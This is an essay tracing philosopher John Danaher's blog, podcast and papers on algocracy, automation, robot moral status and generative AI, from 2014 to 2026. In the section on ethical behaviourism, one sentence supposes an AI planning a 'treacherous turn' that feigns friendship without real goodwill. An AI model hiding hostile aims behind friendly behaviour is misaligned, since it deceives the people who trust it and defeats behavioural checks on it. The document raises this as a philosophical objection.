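Less than two weeks later, Danaher published *Big Data, Predictive Algorithms and the Virtues of Transparency (Part One)* (2014), which discussed an article by Zarsky. He complained that the article was sprawling, like many in law journals, but found a useful structure in it. An organisation that makes predictions collects data, analyses it, and then uses the result. Zarsky gave four reasons for openness about this process: it might make decisions fairer, let outsiders suggest improvements, protect privacy, and respect people's autonomy.

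Danaher tested each reason against the stages. Openness is supposed to promote fairness because the public can shame officials or vote them out. Taxpayers probably care which of their records the tax authority collects, but few could judge the analysis, and the programmers who designed it don't stand for election. Telling people that an agency is mining their data also doesn't protect their privacy unless they can make it stop. When he made this point in the second part, on the IEET site, Danaher rejected "premise (9)", but (9) was his conclusion. He must have meant (8), the claim that notice helps to protect privacy.

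For the fourth reason he wrote:

- (10) We ought to make sure that our predictive policies are legitimate.
- (11) An essential ingredient of legitimacy is comprehensibility.
- (12) Transparency makes policies easier to comprehend.
- (13) So we ought to build transparency into them.

Danaher set aside objections to (11), which he would need again in the journal paper, and concentrated on (12). People couldn't tell from a published list of the data used why the system had picked them out, and the analysis might be too complicated to explain. Zarsky recommended systems that people can interpret, but Danaher suspected that the demand for accuracy would push governments away from them.

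He followed this with a post on the drawbacks of transparency, which the IEET also published. Once people knew how the polygraph worked, they could beat it by controlling their breathing or clenching their muscles, and tax evaders might similarly learn to beat a published algorithm. Some honest people might also stop giving to charity if donations turned out to predict tax evasion. Publishing an algorithm could also create new prejudices, perhaps against groups such as hipsters, who have no organisation to defend them.

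In *Equality, Fairness and the Threat of Algocracy*, posted on 9 April 2014, Danaher discussed Zarsky's argument that automation could treat minorities more fairly. Officials are often biased against minorities without knowing it, so minorities should get fairer treatment if a program makes the choice and officials can't easily override it. Zarsky added that some opposition to automation may come from members of the majority who benefit from the present bias. Danaher replied that the program might learn from data that biased officials had collected. He also saw a conflict between fairness and comprehension, since the more people can "understand and shape" a system, the more room there is for their prejudices.

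That conflict is smaller than he thought, because people can understand a system without being able to shape it. For example, anyone can read a published table of tax rates, but the clerk who applies it can't change the rates for people he dislikes.

### Citron and Pasquale on scoring people

Danaher next reached the problem of experts through credit scores. In *The Scored Society*, the American legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale objected that lenders and others were scoring people by secret and sometimes arbitrary methods. They cited a study of 500,000 customer files at three agencies that were all supposed to measure the same risk. For 29 per cent of the customers, the agencies' scores differed by more than 50 points. A typical scale runs only from 300 to 850. Citron and Pasquale wanted regulators to test the systems, and individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge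 a bad score.

Danaher mostly agreed, and he wasn't persuaded by the standard objection that openness lets people cheat. A score that people can easily cheat may be a bad score, and secrecy had done little to prevent the financial crisis of 2008. But he doubted many people would use their new rights. He also feared the reforms would mainly empower the experts who could understand the systems, which would bring back Estlund's problem. That worry is more justified for the regulators than for the right of challenge, which at least belongs to the person with the bad score, even if she needs an expert's help to use it.

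### The 2016 paper

Danaher collected these posts in *Algocracy and other Problems with Big Data (Series Index)* (2014), where he wrote that the Morozov post had "kicked everything off" and that he was working on a longer paper. That paper was *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), and the IEET announced its publication in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* on 21 January 2016.

In the paper, Danaher credits the word "algocracy" to the sociologist A. Aneesh, who had used it from 2006 in studies of global labour. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020) gives Aneesh the same credit. An IEET page of November 2014 for a podcast interview, *John Danaher on "Will the Future be Ruled by Algorithm?"*, wrongly credits Danaher with coining it. For Aneesh, prices structure what people do in a market, rules in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. Danaher kept this meaning and applied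 it to public decisions. He used "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit human participation, with or without a person supervising them, rather than a seizure of power by computers.

After setting out Estlund's argument as (1) to (4), Danaher gave his own:

- (5) Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow humans to take part in them and understand them.
- (6) Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for humans to do either.
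- (7) So reliance on algocratic systems is a threat to legitimate decision-making procedures.

In the paper, Danaher keeps the structure of the post's argument and still illustrates it with Morozov's smartphones and barbed wire. He removes "freedom and autonomy" from both premises, which makes the argument easier to defend because people who gain control of their lives by tracking themselves are no longer counterexamples. He now lists self-tracking among the benefits of algorithms. He also replaces "prevents" with "limits the scope for", which is easier to prove.

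In the paper, Danaher separated two worries that the post had not distinguished. Hiddenness is the secret collection of personal data, which is a matter of privacy. Opacity is the inability of human beings to follow the reasoning behind a decision. His argument concerned only opacity. He thought that writers such as Morozov discussed opacity in the language of privacy because hiddenness had overshadowed it. But Morozov treated privacy as part of the argument about democracy, so the paper's position is further from his than the post's was.

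Danaher's main example was an Amazon warehouse. A program assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so books may sit next to kitchen goods, and a worker can find things only by following a route that the program plots. The workers know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. The example illustrates opacity vividly, but the system has no authority over citizens, and nobody's rights depend on understanding it. Danaher thought a tax authority, by contrast, must let people examine the factors that lead it to suspect them, though it need not show them every line of code.

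He also had a better answer to his old question about whether algorithms had to be incomprehensible. He said they don't have to be in principle, but three things make it likely. Companies and governments keep their methods secret. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and programmers often can't tell why they produced a given result. And each new program usually runs on top of many others, so someone who understands one might still not understand the whole.

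### Resistance and accommodation

Most of the new material in the paper concerns how to respond to government by algorithm. Danaher rejected Morozov's call for resistance, partly because the technology is everywhere and partly because it does good. Algorithms can help an understaffed tax office find evaders or an electricity grid use more renewable power. Drawing on his April post, he added that they might treat minorities more fairly if their designers took care.

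Danaher favoured a mixed view of legitimacy, on which both procedures and outcomes count, and he weighed the loss of understanding against the gains. Under (5), however, procedures *must* allow for understanding. If that is a strict requirement, no amount of extra tax revenue can make up for breaking it. He probably meant that understanding is one good among several, since he wrote of tradeoffs throughout. In that case (5) is too strong, and an opaque system could still be legitimate on balance.

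He then examined four ways to keep the algorithms and the people too:

- **Human review.** European law already gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine. Danaher objected that a reviewer can't check a system that nobody understands. If only experts understand it, everyone else has to defer to them, and epistocracy replaces algocracy.
- **Enhancement.** Danaher had suggested in a 2013 paper that drugs or implants might help ordinary citizens keep up with experts. In the new paper he discusses "Danaher's proposal" in the third person, presumably so that referees wouldn't recognise him, and finds it unpersuasive. He uses Agar's distinction between modest and radical enhancement to explain why. A modestly enhanced person still couldn't follow a calculation involving billions of pieces of data.
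- **Watching the watchers.** The inventor Steve Mann wanted citizens to record officials as officials record them. A recording may help someone prove what happened at a police stop, but it won't explain why an algorithm chose them. Danaher included this idea partly because the writer David Brin had proposed it in a comment on the Morozov post.
- **Partnership.** Everyone might have an AI assistant to interpret the other systems. But someone else would have to build it, and experience with teams of humans and chess computers suggested that the best human partners were those who deferred to the machine. People might also merge with machines, but then, Danaher thought, there might be no separate individuals left to protect. He had ended the 2014 post with a similar thought.

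Danaher thought that a combination of review and enhancement had the best chance. The law could permit only systems that a very able human can understand, and enhancement could bring everyone else up to that level. He wasn't optimistic that the enhancement technology would arrive in time.

His standard may be too demanding. He acknowledged that citizens already rely on experts to explain medicine, economics and much of the law, but replied that this is a compromise we should probably overcome if we can. But if present governments are legitimate despite this compromise, relying on experts to check an algorithm shouldn't make a government illegitimate either.

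### Later criticism

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* concedes that opacity is a challenge but objects that, in practice, many public systems use simple models, such as decision trees, which people can follow. There are also promising ways to explain particular results from complicated models. Danaher had anticipated some of this, noting that "interpretable" often means interpretable by trained specialists, which isn't enough for citizens. Still, (6) is clearly less true of a short decision tree than of a large neural network.

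In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) challenged (5) itself. He argued that opacity makes a government illegitimate when it leads to violations of people's rights or of the duties rulers owe them, not on its own. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concluded that critics of algocracy need a different argument.

Danaher doesn't appear to have published a reply, but his paper suggests one. Most of the systems he describes work inside ordinary government, where officials choose them and act on the results. Those officials have duties. A tax inspector who can't tell a woman why she is under investigation has failed to give her reasons, whether or not the program owes her any. This reply wouldn't work for a government with no officials left, where Volkov's objection is strongest. Opacity remains a leading concern. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*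 (2026) puts it first among three problems, arguing that even correct decisions look arbitrary when nobody can justify them.

### Was the blog worth the time?

In September 2014, between the post and the paper, Danaher gave seven reasons for thinking that blogging helps academic work. Two were about writing. Blogging had made writing a daily habit, and he found posts less daunting than articles, so he could often finish a post and use the momentum to go straight on to "a more serious article".

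The blog helped Danaher understand what he read, let him build an article in pieces, as he had with the one on hyperagency, and led him to research subjects he hadn't planned to work on. In *Can blogging be academically valuable?* he traced two more papers to posts. The first, a critique in *Criminal Law and Philosophy*, grew out of a two-part overview of a book by the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who defends capital punishment as a way for a community to purge itself of extreme evil. The second, in the *International Journal for Philosophy of Religion*, came from the posts on skeptical theism and replied to Anderson, who had argued that the good may lie in God's permitting an evil.

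The next reason was that authors he had written about often got in touch, and some invited him to give talks or commented on his drafts. The last was that he could teach from the blog. His posts on mental illness and the ethics of prostitution became class material, and a few students started their own blogs.

Most of Danaher's colleagues were sceptical of the blog. They thought he might have had up to ten more papers if he had written a tenth as many words for peer review. That estimate wasn't absurd, since the blog had taken roughly 2,500 to 3,700 hours (10 to 15 hours a week for nearly five years), enough for 250 to 370 hours on each of the ten papers. They also thought that someone employed in a law school should write about law.

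Danaher answered that the choice was false because he could use the same post for research and teaching. That answers the complaint about time better than the complaint about law, since a paper on divine permission does little for a legal scholar's reputation. He also admitted that he had blogged for his whole academic career and so had no "control" state for comparison. The papers he listed show that posts could become publications, but not that he published more than he would have without the blog. The later algocracy paper is a stronger example. He developed its argument over several posts and even incorporated a reader's comment, although he might have read Morozov and Zarsky without the blog.

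## Readers, reposts, the podcast and the blog up to 2026

In September 2014 Danaher had two view counters on the blog, and their totals differed by more than 200,000. Google's was about six weeks from 1,000,000 and rising by 35,000 a month, which implies a total of around 950,000. The other, from a company called Bravenet, was in the low 700,000s. It missed some visits from the discussion site Reddit, which may explain part of the gap. In *Can blogging be academically valuable?*, Danaher reported both counts, guessed that the lower was nearer the truth, and called the blog only "sort of" popular.

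Neither figure measures how many people read the blog. Someone who opened all seven posts on Bostrom's book added seven views, and a visit counted the same whether the person finished the post or left after one sentence. With about 650 posts in the archive, 35,000 views a month averages roughly 54 per post, though a few popular posts probably received a large share.

### Reposts, links and press

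Danaher said that he got many more readers from reposts on other websites than from the blog itself, and he singled out the IEET, where he was an affiliate scholar. Its executive director, James Hughes, is a leading advocate of transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The IEET's site published articles on subjects such as longevity, futurism and artificial intelligence, and its regular readers had presumably come for those.

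On 15 January 2015 the IEET named the post on Morozov first among its three editor's choices for 2014, in *#1 Editor's Choice Award*. The award was for writing that contributed to "transhumanism and technoprogressivism", the latter being roughly the view that technical progress is good when democracies steer it. The editors chose the winner, while the article with the most hits was Ramez Naam's *2014 Was a Good Year*. So the prize shows that a sympathetic organisation admired the post, but not that many people read it.

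The libertarian magazine *Reason* introduced Danaher to a different audience, one that might well have cared about state power without having heard of him or Estlund. Its short notice, *The Rise of Algocracy*, contrasted a bad book recommendation, which does little harm, with algorithms that guide government monitoring and enforcement. The notice described Danaher as a law lecturer and didn't mention the blog. Lero, an Irish software research centre, says in its profile of him that his work has also appeared in *Wired*, *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*. That is good evidence that his ideas spread, but it doesn't show that readers also saw his numbered premises.

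Many of the IEET's readers probably had opinions about enhancement long before they saw anyone set out the case against it in premises. Danaher's posts could teach them something, but they were already interested in the subject. Readers who came to the blog with no prior interest are harder to find, and those who left a record mostly worked in or near universities. In December 2015 a member of Galway's learning technologies team wrote on LearnTechGalway about hearing Danaher speak. She recognised one of his reasons for blogging, which was to explain things to himself. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, found Danaher's work on digital copies of people through the blog in 2024. He was less worried than Danaher, reasoning that a good copy could do his job while he visited the Galapagos.

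### The podcast

Danaher started a podcast in April 2016 as part of "The Threat of Algocracy and the Transhumanist Project", a research project at Galway funded by the Irish Research Council. Announcing it on Philosophical Disquisitions, he said the project would cover how technology creates new structures of government, how it alters the bodies of the people being governed, and what both changes mean for values such as liberty and privacy. The project combined two subjects that he had mostly treated in separate series.

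Most episodes are interviews, with an occasional audio essay. In the first, Danaher spent an hour with Tal Zarsky revisiting the questions about bias, transparency and cheating from his own 2014 posts. Danaher posted a list of topics with timestamps and links to the relevant papers.

He released 16 episodes that year and listed them in *The Algocracy and Transhumanism Podcast (Episodes 2016)*. The guests included Hughes on the history of transhumanism, the philosopher David Gunkel on whether robots could be persons, and Anders Sandberg on the effects of the growing gap between computer and human speeds. By 2019 there were more than 60 episodes. The numbering had reached 110 by June 2023, and a separate ten-part series with the philosopher Sven Nyholm ended that December, bringing the total to about 120.

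An interview suits some questions better than a post does. If Danaher misread Zarsky in a post, Zarsky had to write in to correct him, but on the podcast he could do it immediately. However, a listener can't go back to a numbered premise as easily as a reader can.

### July 2017

Danaher kept writing about religion after he began writing about algorithms. Over eight days in July 2017, he published two posts on religious arguments, a podcast interview and the announcement of a paper.

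On 21 July he used a book by Benjamin Jantzen to examine the claim that some organisms are too complex to have evolved. He apologised for returning to a debate that had been "all the rage" when he was a student. Two days later he followed Alexander George's reading of David Hume on miracles, which he put roughly like this:

- (1) If false testimony would be no more miraculous than the religious miracle it reports, it is not rational to believe in the miracle on that testimony.
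- (2) The testimony for the miracles of religion is like this.
- (3) So it is not rational to believe in those miracles.

George and Danaher think Hume left room for testimony to establish a miracle, though many readers take him to rule it out. Hume imagined that writers in every language agreed that the whole earth went dark for eight days in January 1600, and he thought such testimony might be enough. Danaher found (1) fairly robust but thought Hume's support for (2) was weaker, because Christian apologists dispute what Hume says about the witnesses and because Hume was too quick to assume that religious people lack common sense.

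On 26 July Danaher released episode 27, in which Frédéric Gilbert discussed brain implants that predict events such as seizures. Some implants only advise the patient while others act automatically, and the two kinds may affect a patient's autonomy differently. On 28 July, in another post headed *New Paper*, Danaher announced an article for the journal *Sophia* against the theory that acts are obligatory because God commands them. He objected that reasonable non-believers have no access to the commands, so the theory struggles to explain their obligations. He had also developed this objection in earlier posts.

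A reader who came for the posts on implants might have stayed for those on Hume, but the mix of subjects also made it hard to say who the blog was for.

### From posts on work to *Automation and Utopia*

Danaher posted less often over time. He had passed 650 posts by September 2014 and 1,000 by the time his first solo book came out in 2019, which suggests about 135 posts a year up to September 2014 and about 70 a year from then until 2019. The totals are too rough to give a figure for any single year.

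Some of those posts contributed to the book. In September 2015 Danaher started an index on the blog of his posts on automation and jobs, which grew to 18 posts. Five were about whether machines will put people out of work for good. The economist David Autor doubted that they will, partly because machines often make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but Danaher thought Autor underestimated what machines would learn to do. Most of the other posts were about whether the end of work would be a bad thing. In one, he argued that a just state should be neutral between ideas of the good life, that a life of leisure is one such idea, and that there may therefore be a right not to work.

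When Danaher announced *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he sent readers to this series for a taste of it. He said that books about the future often left him "underwhelmed" by their arguments, and that he wanted readers who disagreed with his to be able to find where he had gone wrong. The book defends four propositions:

- Work is bad for most people most of the time, so we should hasten its automation.
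- Automating the rest of life threatens human flourishing, because it undermines achievement, manipulates people and makes the world more opaque.
- People could merge with machines to stay relevant, but this is risky and may not be as good as it sounds.
- They could instead retreat to virtual worlds, and there are strong reasons to prefer this.

The first two are in some tension. Many people achieve things mainly at work, so hastening its end might worsen the harm that the second describes. Danaher had part of an answer in a post on Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, who list four goods of work besides money: excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. He argued that people can find these elsewhere. That is easy to believe about excellence and community, since players of a game can become superb at it and make friends, but harder to believe about contribution if machines already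 meet everyone's needs. On Smuts's theory, which Danaher had used in his article on hyperagency, a life gets its meaning from contribution, so life in a virtual utopia seems to have rather little meaning.

### Ethical behaviourism

Danaher also used the blog to explain and correct an academic paper on robots. *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, which has 166 citations according to Galway's research site, defends ethical behaviourism, the view that a robot's behaviour can be enough to show that it has moral status. He then rewrote the main arguments from scratch for a lecture at Tilburg University on 24 September 2019. In the introduction to the published text, which Digital Podcast reproduces, he promised a "snappier and clearer form" and replies to the audience.

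Danaher went further in *Ethical Behaviourism and the Moral Risks of Human-Robot Relationships* (2021). According to most theories, a being matters morally because of something mental, such as the ability to suffer. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so people rely on behaviour. He concluded that if a robot consistently acts as though it can suffer, people should treat it as though it can. He meant that behaviour is sufficient evidence of suffering, not that suffering is behaviour. He also withdrew an earlier claim that his view could be "strictly agnostic" about which mental properties matter, and called it "relatively agnostic" instead.

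*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the strongest version of the theory depends on inference to the best explanation, that is, on accepting whichever explanation best accounts for the evidence. If so, it matters how engineers built a robot, because one programmed to cry out when struck would do so whether or not it felt anything. Danaher replied in 2021 that evidence about a being's inner workings either depends on behavioural evidence for its authority or is outweighed by it. The first part is plausible, since scientists learned which brain states go with pain partly by watching and asking people. But once they know this, they can use it to doubt that a particular cry expresses pain.

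Danaher applied ethical behaviourism to friendship and love, which raises another problem. Both require real goodwill, but an AI planning a treacherous turn would pass a behavioural test for friendship without having any.

Most of the 2021 post is about moral risk. Danaher set out a general argument for caution, shortened here:

- (1) Someone must choose between A and B without knowing which is morally acceptable.
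- (2) The answer depends on a moral fact, X, that they don't know.
- (3) If X is true, A is wrong and B is acceptable.
- (4) If X is false, both are acceptable, but A has little extra benefit.
- (5) People ought to minimise expected moral costs.
- (6) So they should choose B.

If A is eating meat and X is the claim that the suffering of farm animals matters a great deal, the argument favours giving up meat. Some philosophers make a similar case for including robots in the moral community, because wrongly excluding a being that can suffer seems much worse than wrongly caring for one that can't. Danaher was reluctant to accept this quickly. Concern for robots could take attention from people and prevent useful work, so (4) may be false here, though kindness to robots might also make people kinder in general. He also reported Dan Moller's objection that we should ignore very small risks, such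 as the risk that the pebbles Danaher drives over in his driveway are conscious.

He proposed that the standard of evidence should vary with the stakes. A robot should have to match humans in many ways and settings if wrongly granting it a status would do serious harm, but a brief resemblance might be enough if wrongly denying the status would be worse. This makes sense as a rule for how to treat robots, but not for what to believe about them, because a robot's groan isn't better evidence of pain just because ignoring it could do great harm.

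### Generative AI

Between March and June 2023, Danaher released eight interviews about GPT and similar language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Robert Long explained why the models probably weren't sentient, Miles Brundage of OpenAI talked about the models' risks and regulation, and Matthijs Maas described past cases of societies holding back a technology.

In May he also published an essay on Philosophical Disquisitions about what he called cognitive inflation. He thought that plentiful artificial intelligence would lower the value of human intelligence, just as too much money lowers the value of each unit, and that the few companies controlling the supply of AI would benefit at other people's expense. He later admitted that many readers hated the essay.

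The philosopher Daniel Dennett called that month for a ban on "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. Danaher answered in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, using the same method as in 2010. He first tried an argument from the analogy with counterfeit money, decided that it left out Dennett's concern for freedom, and replaced it:

- (1) Anything that risks destroying democracy or freedom should be illegal, with severe punishment for those responsible.
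- (2) Counterfeit people risk destroying both.
- (3) So they should be illegal, with severe punishment for those who create them.

For (2), Dennett argued that people instinctively trust whatever seems human, and that powerful companies can exploit this until citizens are misled or stop paying attention. Danaher mentioned several replies, such as digital watermarks, but he was more interested in a possible motive, that highly educated people, himself included, feared losing their advantage. Three early studies had found that generative AI helped less skilled workers most.

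This is an interesting guess about academics, but it isn't an objection to (1) or (2), which could be true whatever Dennett's reasons for believing them. Danaher conceded this at the end and added that the owners of the AI systems might gain far more than any worker. He returned to these findings in a paper for the journal *Cognition*, which he announced on 30 July 2024 in *Generative AI and the Future of Equality Norms*. There he asked how the technology might change what people mean by equality of opportunity.

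Two weeks earlier he had announced on Philosophical Disquisitions a paper with Nyholm about digital duplicates, AI copies of particular people. A commenter called it "word salad". Danaher and Nyholm would allow a duplicate if the person consents to its creation and continued use, it does at least some good, its makers limit the harms, others who deal with it know it is a duplicate, and the setting doesn't require the real person. The last condition might rule out sending a duplicate to a funeral. They thought the risks were significant and hard to reduce.

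### The blog in 2026

Danaher's latest known post is dated 30 July 2024, and no Substack edition is known, so it isn't clear whether the blog is still active in 2026. By 2023 he was inviting people to subscribe to a newsletter. All four comments under the July 2024 post are advertisements, whereas commenters ten years earlier included David Brin.

Other academic bloggers had noticed a decline. Mark Carrigan, a sociologist with 4,593 posts on his own site, wrote in 2022 that personal academic blogs took too much time and that social media had taken their audience. Newsletters and group blogs were doing better. By then he kept his notes in private software and maintained his blog mostly out of nostalgia.

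Eric Schwitzgebel, an American philosopher, was more cheerful when he marked twenty years of his own blog on 30 April 2026. In The Splintered Mind (2026), he recalled that graduate students everywhere used to check the blogs to put off their work. He thought most academic blogs died after the rise of Facebook and Twitter, and that the recent revival on Substack was "nothing like the old days". He still writes about a thousand words a week, half the length of a typical Danaher post, and copies his posts to Substack. He writes for philosophers, students and people outside universities who already enjoy rigorous but accessible books, and Danaher's readers are probably similar.

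Danaher's podcast still has an audience. The tracking site mypodcastdata lists no episode after December 2023, but it recorded the show at number 77 in Apple's British philosophy chart on 9 June 2026.
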